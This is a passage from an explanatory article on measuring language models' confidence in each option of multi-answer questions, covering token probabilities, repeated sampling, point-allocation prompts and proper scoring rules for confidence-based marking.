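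The label in second place is often not the one the model writes next, so it may not be the next most likely to be correct. The models did not write it next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval and 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions, depending on the model. In 78% to 90% of the SemEval cases where a model passed over the label, the label never appeared in the list.

A low first-step probability for a later label isn't a fault in itself, since the imaginary model above shows the same pattern. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models classify one label at a time. Stronger evidence for this comes from simple classifiers they trained on the model's activations while it wrote the first label. For the 70B model on GoEmotions, the classifiers' F1 score for predicting the labels the model would write was 0.856, but it dropped to 0.440 for labels after the first. F1 combines the share of predicted labels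 that are right with the share of right labels that are predicted, and 1 is perfect. The drop on SemEval was much smaller, from 0.844 to 0.758, so the models may plan further ahead on some tasks than on others.

### Recovering a probability for each label

Ma and colleagues tested four ways to get separate label probabilities without further training. The one that takes the least compute compares each label with the word "none". At the first label, the user subtracts the score of "none" from the score of each label and converts the difference $d$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-d})$. In the table of odds above, this would give the correct probabilities if "none" had a score of 0, which corresponds to odds of 1. A would get 5.67/(5.67 + 1) = 0.85 and B would get 1.50/(1.50 + 1) = 0.60. But every probability depends on the score of "none", and if that score is too low,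 every label gets a probability above 0.5.

Another method is to ask the model about each label separately. The user gives it the text and one label, asks whether the label is reasonable, and reads the probability of the word "reasonable". Ma and colleagues avoided "yes" and "no" because with those words the models sometimes favoured the better-fitting of two labels even when both applied. This method takes one model call per label, so seven for GoEmotions and six for MFRC.

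Pairwise comparison prompts the language model to choose which of two labels fits the text better. Covering every pair, with "none" counted as a label, takes 28 calls for GoEmotions and 21 for MFRC. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for ranking from paired contests, then gives each label a strength. The sigmoid of the difference between two labels' strengths should match the probability that the first beats the second. A label's final probability is its predicted chance of beating "none".

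In the last method, the model writes its list once, and each label's confidence is the highest probability that label reaches at any step. If "anger" has a probability of 0.97 at the first step, and "sadness" rises from 0.02 at the first step to 0.90 at the second, their confidences are 0.97 and 0.90.

The table compares these methods with a baseline that gives the labels the model wrote a probability of almost 1 and all others almost 0. Each error is the absolute difference between the method's probability for a label and the share of human annotators who chose it, summed over all labels.

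| Method | Model calls per text | GoEmotions, 70B | GoEmotions, 8B | MFRC, 70B | MFRC, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written labels as 1, others as 0 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.07 | 2.21 |
| Comparison with "none" | 1 | 4.71 | 5.42 | 1.85 | 4.82 |
| Separate question per label | 7 or 6 | 1.32 | 3.21 | 1.27 | 3.03 |
| Pairwise comparison | 28 or 21 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 2.11 | 3.83 |
| Highest probability over all steps | 1 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 0.92 | 1.58 |

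An error of 4.71 over seven emotions averages 0.67 per label. Most emotions are absent from most texts, so comparison with "none" must have given high probabilities to many emotions that no annotator chose. Taking the highest probability over all steps has the lowest error in every column. On GoEmotions, though, it barely beats the baseline, and each test set had only 200 texts. Asking about each label separately matches the baseline on GoEmotions with the 70B model but does far worse with the 8B model, which suggests that a model has to be fairly capable to judge labels one at a time.

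The baseline does much worse on a measure that heavily penalises near-zero probabilities for labels that annotators chose. For the 70B model on GoEmotions, it scored 24.11, compared with 3.60 for separate questions and 4.04 for the highest probability over all steps (lower is better). The baseline's score depends partly on how close to zero the researchers set the probability of unwritten labels. A weakness of both measures, as Ma and colleagues point out, is that giving every label the same low probability, such as 0.1, often scores very well because most labels do not apply. For comparison, BERT, a much smaller and older language model that they trained on labelled examples, had summed errors of 0.63 on GoEmotions and 0.43 on MFRC.

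These errors measure agreement with annotators, which differs from confidence in a fixed answer key. Each MFRC post had three annotators, so if only one saw loyalty in a post, the ideal output was 0.33, even for a model that could predict their votes with certainty. On an exam question, the ideal output is 1 for every correct option and 0 for the rest. The ranking of the methods may therefore change on "select all that apply" questions. The tendency to be nearly certain of one label at a time probably carries over, because it was even stronger on Boxes, which has a fixed key. However, Ma and colleagues tested only Llama models, and those are now old.

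For exam-style questions, asking about each option separately seems the best starting point, because a high probability for one option then doesn't lower the probabilities of the others. Xu and colleagues use yes-or-no questions of this kind as a baseline for selecting options in SATA-BENCH.

### What the final answer shows after long reasoning

In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, models wrote their labels straight away. A reasoning model first writes a long argument, which may end with "so A and B are correct". B is then almost certain to appear in the final answer because the text has already named it, so the letter's probability mostly reflects how reliably the model copies its own conclusion.

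*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a model's uncertainty about a question before it reasons from the uncertainty that remains once it has written a particular argument. For a single option, the two are related by

$$P(\text{option selected}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{option selected}\mid r),$$

where $r$ runs over the arguments the model might write. Suppose the model selects B in 60% of its possible replies, and each argument settles the matter completely. The probability of B in the final answer will then be close to 1 in 60% of the replies and close to 0 in the rest. Reading that probability once gives the user hardly more information than reading the answer.

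Measurements on questions with one correct answer fit this account. Kumaran obtained token probabilities for two reasoning models, Gemini Flash 3 on four sets of questions and Qwen 3 235B on three. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons, whereas letter probabilities did better in models that answered without reasoning. In the reasoning models, correctness accounted for a median of only 0.6% of the variation in token-based confidence. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that token-based confidence was above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and that its calibration got worse as the reasoning went on.

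A middling probability in the final answer may still be useful. If the model has written A and B and gives C a probability of 0.5, its reasoning probably didn't settle whether C is correct. A probability near 1 is much harder to interpret, because incorrect reasoning can lead to just as firm a conclusion as correct reasoning.

### Which commercial models return token probabilities

Most of the newest commercial models no longer return token probabilities, or do so only when they answer without reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only when the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so users of these models must choose between reasoning and token probabilities.

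Google introduced log probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later withdrew them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to the reply, this was intentional and applied to all 3.x models.

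xAI's *Inference API* lists the feature as unsupported from grok-4.20 onwards. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. This interface ignores requests for token probabilities and leaves the corresponding field empty. Neither company's interface returns an error message, so a program written for an older model may keep running without the numbers it needs.

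Users who run open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma can read the score of every token, including option letters that a top-five list would omit. With most of the strongest commercial models, the remaining choices are stated confidence and repeated samples.

### Counting how often the model includes each option

Repeated sampling works with any model that returns text. The user asks for the complete set of correct options, repeats the question in separate conversations, and counts the share of replies that include each option. With $N$ replies, where $S_n$ is the set of options in reply $n$, the confidence in option $i$ is

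$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of sets } S_n \text{ that contain } i}{N}.$$

Suppose twenty replies match the earlier example, with {A} eight times, {A,B} six times, {B,C} three times and {A,B,C} three times. A appears in 17 replies, B in 12, C in 6 and D in none, so the confidences are 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0. They add up to 1.75, the average number of options per reply. Sampling works well for lists because B counts whether it comes first or follows A. Sampling also helps with reasoning models, since each reply contains a new argument.

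The usual formula for single-answer questions, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also uses, defines confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. If we applied it to whole sets, {A} would get a confidence of 8/20, or 0.40. That is a reasonable estimate for exact-match scoring, but it doesn't give the user a confidence for B. Asking for just one correct answer doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Wang and colleagues, 18 of 20 replies name a suitable headache medicine, but acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3 because most of the other correct replies name ibuprofen.

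A count from a limited number of replies is also noisy. If the model includes an option with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is about 0.11 for $p = 0.60$ and $N = 20$. Estimates between 0.38 and 0.82 would therefore be unsurprising. With 100 replies the standard error falls to 0.05, and halving it always takes four times as many replies. Extreme counts need care too. An option that the model includes 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of being absent from all twenty replies, so a count of zero doesn't justify a confidence of zero.

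How much the noise matters depends on how the confidence is used. If 0.60 is the right confidence for an option, its expected squared error is 0.24, and estimating the confidence from twenty replies adds only 0.012. The noise matters more with a fixed cut-off. If the user accepts every option that appears in at least half the replies, this option has about a one in eight chance of being rejected.

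Twenty sampled replies cover all the options, whether there are four or forty. Separate true-or-false questions need one call per option, but where token probabilities are available, each call gives a probability without sampling noise. Separate questions therefore take fewer calls for a short list and an open model, while sampling becomes more attractive if the list is long or the model hides its token probabilities.

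The counts also depend on temperature, a constant that divides all the scores before the softmax step. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values push them towards 0 and 1, and near zero the model gives almost the same reply every time. If each inclusion were a single yes-or-no choice, a temperature of 0.5 would square the odds and turn confidences of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30 into 0.97, 0.69 and 0.16. Samples for estimating confidence should therefore normally use a temperature of 1.

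Some providers no longer let developers choose the temperature. OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting when a GPT-6 model reasons. Anthropic's compatibility interface rejects temperatures below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models and treats any higher value as 1. It also allows only one reply per request, so twenty samples take twenty requests.

### When agreement reflects habit

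Repeated samples measure how often the model gives an answer, which can be very different from how often that answer is correct. Yax and colleagues measured the two separately on questions with one correct answer. Their measure of consistency is 1 when a model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly, whichever option is correct. On many four-option medical questions, the open model Qwen3.5-9B kept choosing the same wrong option and gave the correct one a probability below 25%, which is worse than random guessing.

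A model with the fixed misconception that loratadine relieves headaches would include the drug in all twenty replies to a multi-answer question about headache treatments, so its confidence in that option and its squared error would both be 1. A hundred more replies would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Similarly, a model that has never linked aspirin with headaches will omit it every time.

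The examples in a prompt can also affect how many options a model selects. Ma and colleagues found that the share of replies with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples in the prompt. The inclusion frequencies add up to the average number of options per reply, so examples that all have one correct option can pull the total towards 1 regardless of the question. It is safer to leave out the examples or to use ones with a realistic mix of numbers of correct options.

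Varying the prompt exposes some of these habits. If all the frequencies rise when the examples contain more correct options, the examples are influencing how many options the model selects. Averaging over several sets of examples reduces this effect, and averaging over several orders of the options reduces the effect of their position. Shuffling or rewording won't remove a firm misconception, so the user can detect it only by comparing the frequencies with an answer key.

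## Asking the model to divide points among the options

An allocation format gives the model a fixed total to divide among the options, so it can raise its confidence in one option only by lowering its confidence in another. This removes much of the overconfidence in stated percentages when only one option is correct. When several are correct, it distorts the numbers, and the user often can't recover the model's confidence in each option from them.

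### The format and its variants

A typical prompt uses 100 points:

> Which of these medicines relieve a headache? A) paracetamol, B) ibuprofen, C) aspirin, D) loratadine. Divide 100 points among the options according to how likely each is to be correct. Use all the points.

Asking for probabilities that sum to 1 is the same task on a different scale. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) used this version, called personal point allocation, with 31 models on single-answer questions.

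Some prompts add the entry "None of the above". On an open question, the model can't list every possible answer, so without this entry it would have to divide all the points among its own guesses, however poor they were. On a fixed list, the entry lets the model reject every option.

Adding such an entry doesn't help when several options are correct. A model that is certain paracetamol, ibuprofen and aspirin are all correct can give them an average of only 33 points each, the same as if it knew that only one of the three was correct but not which.

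### Results on questions with one correct answer

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* compared three prompts on questions with one correct answer. The first asked for an answer and a confidence. The second asked for the two best guesses and a confidence in each, which did not have to sum to a fixed total. The third, the allocation prompt, asked the model to distribute confidences summing to 1 across the possible answers.

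The multiple-choice questions came from two medical datasets, MedQA and the harder MedXpertQA, and from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The open-ended questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine several facts, and MedCaseReasoning, where it must diagnose a patient from a case description. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the answer with the highest confidence.

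| Model | Multiple choice: one confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution | Open-ended: one confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 | 0.512 | 0.468 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 |

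Accuracy barely changed with the prompt (GPT-4.1 got 71% to 72% of the multiple-choice questions right), so the improvement came from the confidences. With the distribution, GPT-4.1's confidences also separated right answers from wrong ones better, and its AUROC on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.648 to 0.760. Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose only from 0.658 to 0.670, so that model mostly became less confident. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, gained less, with its average Brier score over the five tasks falling from 0.192 with one confidence to 0.160 with the distribution.

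Most of the gain came from hard questions. On MedXpertQA, where GPT-4.1 was right about 40% of the time, its Brier score fell from 0.559 to 0.309. On MedQA, where it was right 94% of the time, its score was 0.059 with one confidence, 0.052 with two guesses and 0.056 with the distribution. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse on MedQA with the distribution than with one confidence (0.097 against 0.089). This pattern would be expected if the fixed total mainly lowers confidence, because a model that is nearly always right has little overconfidence to reduce.

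The lower numbers can still be much too high. Qwen3-4B answered 17% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.395 with the distribution. Stating 17% every time would have scored 0.14. The paper also scored the whole distribution by adding up the squared errors of all the options, which gave 1.190. An equal split among $k$ options scores $1-1/k$, which is always below 1, so the model would have done better by giving every option the same share.

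The format worsened results on olympiad mathematics. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% when it gave a single confidence to 67.0% when it gave a distribution, and its Brier score rose from 0.240 to 0.298. The paper attributes this to step-by-step calculation, which leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list.

### Rivals and the limit on the total

Considering rivals makes sense on single-answer questions because evidence for a rival is evidence against the favourite. In one of the paper's examples, a question about advertising rules has nine options. Asked for a single confidence, the model gave option I 98%. Asked for two guesses, it gave I 95% and H 35%, which add up to more than 100% even though only one option can be correct. When the confidences had to sum to 100%, it gave I 60% and spread the rest over the other eight.

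But listing alternative answers seems to do little without the limit. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B had a Brier score of 0.236 with two guesses, 0.240 with four, and 0.231 when it gave a confidence for every option, compared with 0.174 for the full distribution. A longer single-confidence prompt, with instructions to consider alternatives and list uncertainties, also did worse than the distribution. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 scored 0.297 with that prompt and 0.208 with the distribution.

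Limiting the total number of points helps because it reflects that exactly one option is correct, which a model may not take into account when it rates each option separately.

The advertising example also shows how the model meets the limit. It first gave the five weakest options 0, for a total of 0.90. It then gave them 0.05 each, which raised the total to 1.15, and finally cut them to 0.02 each. The last change served only to bring the total to 1.00 and reflected no new information about the options.

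### Stating the rule or dividing afterwards

The user can also leave the rule out of the prompt and divide each confidence by the total afterwards. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* argues that models assign confidence more carefully when they have to meet the total themselves. Its tests only partly support this. The table again gives Brier scores for the top answer.

| Model and task | Rule in the prompt | No rule | No rule, divided afterwards |
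|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MedQA | 0.173 | 0.208 | 0.188 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.174 | 0.250 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedXpertQA | 0.395 | 0.721 | 0.216 |
| Qwen3-4B, average | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4.1, MedXpertQA | 0.309 | 0.471 | 0.244 |
| GPT-4.1, average | 0.163 | 0.236 | 0.159 |

Dividing afterwards gives both models the better average, but only because of MedXpertQA. On such hard questions, the models give many options similar confidences, so division lowers the top confidence towards the models' low accuracy. It doesn't make the confidences more informative, as GPT-4.1's AUROC on MedXpertQA was 0.641 after division and 0.656 with the rule in the prompt. On the two easier tasks, stating the rule in the prompt worked better for both models.

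Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested the same choice on problems with known true probabilities. Each problem had three options, exactly one of them correct, and four models gave weighted estimates for each option. The average error was 8.67 percentage points when the prompt required a total of 100%. It was 7.40 points when the prompt did not require this and Jhang rescaled the numbers afterwards, and 6.96 points when each option had a separate prompt before rescaling. The difference between 8.67 and 7.40 was barely statistically significant, and the two versions without the requirement did not differ detectably. None of the changes clearly improved how often the model's top option was correct.

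These results favour a fixed total on single-answer questions but do not show who should enforce it. A user with a few hundred marked questions can try both.

### Drift towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people who divide probability among a list of events tend to give them shares that are too close to equal. They suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. The same belief therefore produces different probabilities when the list is longer or divides the possibilities differently.

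The wording of a question can have this effect even without a list. In an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), participants read part of a recommendation letter and judged a candidate's chance of getting a job. The median judgment was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and 23% when it suggested a comparison with all the candidates. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated this and three other studies from the same article with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the probability judgments, including this one, and no consistent effect in one of the judgment tasks or in a choice between bets.

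A similar pattern appears when people divide things other than probability. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports that people divided money among beneficiaries differently depending on how the options were grouped.

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the person's real support for an event and an equal share. With $k$ events and a weight $w$ on the equal share, a simple version is

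$$\text{reported} = (1-w)\,p + \frac{w}{k}.$$

If $w$ is 0.3, a person who believes an option is 70% likely will report 57% when there are four options and 53% when there are eight. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) also model the influence of the person's earlier answers, and use their model to correct the reported numbers.

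These studies are about people, and a language model may not behave the same way. A user can check by adding a few absurd options to a single-answer question, which should hardly change the points for the leading option. The drift would be harder to detect on multi-answer questions, because 25 points for each of four options could reflect drift, complete ignorance or certainty that all four are correct.

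### What the points mean when several options are correct

"Divide 100 points" has no obvious meaning when the answer key has several members. One natural reading is that the correct options share the total equally, so the ideal reply to a question with the key {A,B} is 50, 50, 0 and 0. Suppose the examiner marks each reply by its squared distance from these ideal shares. The expected squared error is lowest when the model reports the average of the possible values, so the best report for option $i$ is its expected share of the key:

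$$s_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{P(S)}{|S|},$$

where the sum runs over every key $S$ that contains option $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of options in that key. Wydmuch, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2018), in *A no-regret generalization of hierarchical softmax to extreme multi-label classification*, derive the same formula for classifiers that train on one randomly picked correct label per example.

In the running example with options A to D, each key's probability is now split equally among its members:

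| Answer key | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.40 | 0.40 | | | |
| {A,B} | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | | |
| {B,C} | 0.15 | | 0.075 | 0.075 | |
| {A,B,C} | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| Expected share | | 0.60 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Expected share × 1.75 | | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Per-option confidence | | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

Multiplying the shares by 1.75, the expected number of correct options, gives A an impossible probability of 1.05. It gives B 0.48, so a user who accepts everything above 50% would reject an option that is 60% likely to be correct. No single multiplier can recover both confidences, because A's share is 71% of its confidence and B's is 46%. These ratios differ because A is often the only correct option and then gets all the points, whereas B is correct only when another option is too, so the points are always split.

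Rescaling recovers part of the loss if the user knows the expected count. The Brier score, averaged over the four keys, is 0.194 for the raw shares, 0.155 after multiplying them by that count (with A capped at 1), and 0.144 for the true confidences.

The shares can even put the options in the wrong order. In an example from Wydmuch and colleagues, the answer key is {X} with probability 0.1, {X,Y} with probability 0.5 and {Z} with probability 0.4. X is the most likely to be correct, at 0.6, followed by Y at 0.5 and Z at 0.4. But their expected shares are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, which puts Z first. Wydmuch and colleagues prove that this reversal cannot happen when the options are independent of one another.

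*Multilabel reductions* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2019) also analyses a rule that scores the reply once for each correct option, as if that option were the only right answer. Under this rule, the best reply gives each option a share of the points equal to its confidence divided by the expected number of correct options, as in the softmax classifiers that Ullah and colleagues describe. Multiplying by 1.75 therefore does recover the original confidences. The same belief about A can appear as 60 points or 49, depending on the marking rule, and if the prompt doesn't state a rule, the meaning of the points depends on the model.

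### When the number of correct options is known

The difficulty disappears if the examiner says how many options are correct, as in a Pick-N item. If exactly $m$ options are correct, each of them has a share of $1/m$, so any option's expected share is the model's confidence in it divided by $m$. Multiplying the expected share by $m$ recovers the confidence.

Suppose exactly two of four options are correct, and the model assigns probability 0.5 to the key {A,B}, 0.3 to {A,C} and 0.2 to {B,C}. The expected shares are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. Doubling them gives 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, the total probability of the keys that contain each option.

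The prompt should state this rule, for example by saying that exactly two options are correct and that no option may have more than 50 points. Without the cap, a model might give one option 70 points, which doubles to 140%.

### Repairs when the number is unknown

The simplest repair is a separate allocation for each option:

> For each option, divide 100 points between "correct" and "incorrect".

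Exactly one of the two words applies to each option, so the fixed total is legitimate. Menon and colleagues compare five methods and show that only treating each label as its own yes-or-no problem has the per-option probabilities as its ideal outputs. The drawback is that the options no longer share a single total, which removes the limit that reduced overconfidence on single-answer questions. If models drift towards equal shares as people do, they would now drift towards 50%. With $w$ at 0.3, an option with an underlying probability of 2% in the model would be reported at 16%, which would be a serious problem on a long list of mostly wrong options.

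A model may also keep making its numbers sum to 1 when the prompt no longer requires it. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each question, with a confidence for each. On single-answer questions with some of the evidence removed, fewer than 30% of the sets of three contained the correct answer, so the confidences should usually have summed to well below 1. The training allowed lower totals, but it didn't remove the model's strong tendency to make them equal 1.

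Puri and colleagues also trained the model on medical cases where several diagnoses could be correct, with no limit on total confidence. The model was well calibrated over all three answers, with an ECE of 0.04. However, each set of three contained only 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, so the task gives little evidence that a model can learn to use totals above 1 when several answers are correct.

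Another repair is to ask for a distribution over the number of correct options. In the running example, the probabilities are 0.40 for one, 0.45 for two and 0.15 for three. This gives the expected count of 1.75, but a single allocation multiplied by 1.75 still leaves A at 1.05. The model has to provide a separate allocation for each possible count. If $s_{i\mid m}$ is the share of option $i$ when exactly $m$ options are correct, then

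$$p_i = \sum_m P(m)\, m\, s_{i\mid m}.$$

In the example, A's expected share of the total is 1 when one option is correct and 1/3 when two or three are correct. Its confidence is therefore 0.40 × 1 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 × 1/3 + 0.15 × 3 × 1/3 = 0.85, which is the correct value.

The model could instead divide the total among whole answer sets. Exactly one set is the true key, so the probabilities should again sum to 1, and the sets now compete with each other, as the options did to good effect on single-answer questions. An option's confidence is the sum of the probabilities of the sets that contain it. The user also gets the probability of each complete key, which exact-match scoring requires. However, the number of sets doubles with each added option. The table compares how many numbers the model would have to write for one question if it included every value.

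| Format | 4 options | 8 options | 15 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct/incorrect split for each option | 8 | 16 | 30 |
| Number of correct options, with an allocation for each | 17 | 65 | 226 |
| All answer sets | 16 | 256 | 32,768 |

For long lists, the model could name the five most probable sets and put the rest of the total on "any other set". This gives only a range for each option's confidence. If the listed sets that contain aspirin add up to 0.55 and "any other set" has 0.20, the confidence in aspirin is between 0.55 and 0.75.

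## Marking rules that reward honest confidence

If stated confidence doesn't affect the mark, a student loses nothing by writing 95% instead of 60%. Teachers have long dealt with this by making the mark depend on it. *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests* (Echternacht, 1971) traces the practice back about 40 years, to Hevner's method for true/false tests. In 1965 the statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that students can partly know an answer and that tests should detect this. *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966) then gave a way to construct a practically unlimited number of proper marking rules, which are rules that give honest probabilities the highest expected score.

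The rules below come from work on questions with one correct answer, or on single true/false statements. They also apply to multi-answer questions if each option counts as a separate true/false statement.

### Certainty-based marking

The physiologist A. R. Gardner-Medwin introduced certainty-based marking at University College London in 1994. The student gives an answer and then rates their certainty as low, middle or high. *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* (1995) gives the marks in the first two rows below. The last row is the expected mark for a student whose probability of being right is $p$.

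| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark if right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mark if wrong | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Expected mark | $p$ | $4p-2$ | $9p-6$ |

The middle entry, for example, is $2p-2(1-p)=4p-2$. Low and middle certainty have the same expected mark when $p=4p-2$, which gives $p=2/3$. Middle and high have the same expected mark when $4p-2=9p-6$, which gives $p=0.80$. A student should therefore choose low below 67%, middle between 67% and 80%, and high above 80%. On a true/false statement the preferred verdict is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the three levels divide the range from 50% to 100% fairly evenly.

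In the running example, the confidences in options A to D are 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0. As four true/false judgements, they give these certainties:

| Option | Verdict | Chance that the verdict is right | Certainty | Expected mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.85 | high | 1.65 |
| B | true | 0.60 | low | 0.60 |
| C | false | 0.70 | middle | 0.80 |
| D | false | 1.00 | high | 3.00 |
| Total | | | | 6.05 |

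Choosing high for all four options would lower the expected total to 4.35, and choosing low throughout would lower it to 3.15.

The examiner learns a range for the student's confidence in each option from an honest reply. "False, middle" means 20% to 33%, and "true, high" means 80% to 100%, so the scheme can't distinguish 85% from 99%.

### What an extra mark has to cost

The penalties follow from the odds at the switching points. At a probability of 2/3, the odds of being right are 2 to 1, and moving from low to middle confidence adds 1 mark for a right answer and takes away 2 for a wrong one. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and moving from middle to high adds 1 more mark for a right answer and takes away 4 more for a wrong one. In general, if students should claim an extra mark only when their probability of being right is above $a$, a wrong answer must lose them an extra $a/(1-a)$ marks.

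The same calculation gives the penalty for a finer scale. A fourth level that starts at 95%, where the odds are 19 to 1, would give 4 marks for a right answer and −25 for a wrong one. Distinguishing between degrees of near-certainty therefore requires heavy penalties.

Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* describes a trial version for questions with more than two options, with penalties of 0, −1 and −4 and switching points at 50% and 75%. It would suit true/false judgements badly, because nobody would have a reason to choose low confidence. He also discusses a scheme by Hassmén and Hunt with five levels, which earn 20, 54, 74, 94 or 100 points for a right answer and 10, −8, −32, −64 or −120 for a wrong one. This scheme also rewards honesty, with switching points at about 35%, 55%, 62% and 90%, but students find the numbers hard to remember.

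Some published schemes don't reward honesty. One that Gardner-Medwin criticises has three certainty levels, which give 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and deduct the same number for a wrong one. Because the gain and the loss are always equal, students who are more than 50% sure get the best expected mark by choosing the highest level, and those who are less than 50% sure do best to leave the question blank. Students who follow their teacher's advice and choose a lower level when unsure do worse than those who always claim high certainty.

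A continuous scale can have the same fault. Suppose a student who states a confidence $x$ wins $x$ marks if right and loses $x$ if wrong. The expected mark is

$$px-(1-p)x = x(2p-1).$$

When $p$ is above 50%, the expected mark grows with $x$, so the student should claim certainty. With a 60% chance of being right, an honest student expects 0.12 marks, while one who claims 100% expects 0.20. A reply of 100% could then come from a student who is 51% sure or one who is 99% sure. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) compared seven testing methods. It used this rule, under which honesty isn't the best strategy, according to *A Continuous Scoring Function for Confidence-Based Marking using Multiple Choice Questions* (Karlsson and Lunander, 2025).

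### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

To repair the continuous scale, let $T(x)$ be the mark for a right answer with stated confidence $x$, and $F(x)$ the mark for a wrong one. The expected mark is $pT(x)+(1-p)F(x)$. For honesty to be best, its slope must be zero at $x=p$, whatever $p$ is, which requires

$$F'(x) = -\frac{x}{1-x}\,T'(x).$$

This is the price of an extra mark again, now for very small steps. The condition is also sufficient if $T$ increases with $x$. Substituting it into the slope of the expected mark gives

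$$T'(x)\,\frac{p-x}{1-x},$$

which is positive while $x$ is below $p$ and negative once $x$ is above it. The expected mark therefore rises until the student reaches their true probability and falls after that.

Pruss (2026), in *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, proves a more general result that also covers rules with jumps, such as certainty-based marking. Any reward that never decreases as confidence rises has a matching penalty for wrong answers that makes the rule proper. Below 100% confidence, that penalty is unique except for an added constant.

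Different rewards then lead to different rules. For the quadratic rule, start with a mark of $-(1-x)^2$ for a right answer, so that full confidence loses nothing. Its slope is $2(1-x)$, so $F'(x)=-2x$ and the mark for a wrong answer is $-x^2$. In both cases the student loses the squared distance between the confidence and the truth, which is the quantity that the Brier score averages. The expected loss is

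$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. It depends only on the size of the error, so stating 70% instead of 60% adds the same penalty as stating 100% instead of 90%. The second term is the uncertainty that an honest student can't avoid.

The logarithmic rule starts with $T(x)=\ln x$. Its slope is $1/x$, so $F'(x)=-1/(1-x)$ and the mark for a wrong answer is $\ln(1-x)$. The student's mark is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. It has no lower limit, because the logarithm approaches minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

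Both rules score per-option confidences directly, so the user doesn't need to convert each number into a verdict first. For example, an option with a confidence of 0.30 has a squared error of 0.49 if it is correct and 0.09 if it is not.

### Karlsson and Lunander's continuous rule

Karlsson and Lunander, economists at Örebro University in Sweden, wanted a rule that students could follow easily. A right answer earns exactly the stated confidence, so a student who writes 0.80 gets 0.80 marks. The reward is $T(x)=x$ with a slope of 1, so the penalty must satisfy $F'(x)=-x/(1-x)$. Integrating gives

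$$F(x)=x+\ln(1-x)+C.$$

The constant $C$ comes from a second requirement. On a question with $k$ alternatives, one of them correct, a student who knows nothing and honestly states $1/k$ should expect zero marks:

$$\frac1k\cdot\frac1k+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)F\Big(\frac1k\Big)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F\Big(\frac1k\Big)=-\frac{1}{k(k-1)}.$$

Setting the two expressions for $F(1/k)$ equal gives the full penalty formula:

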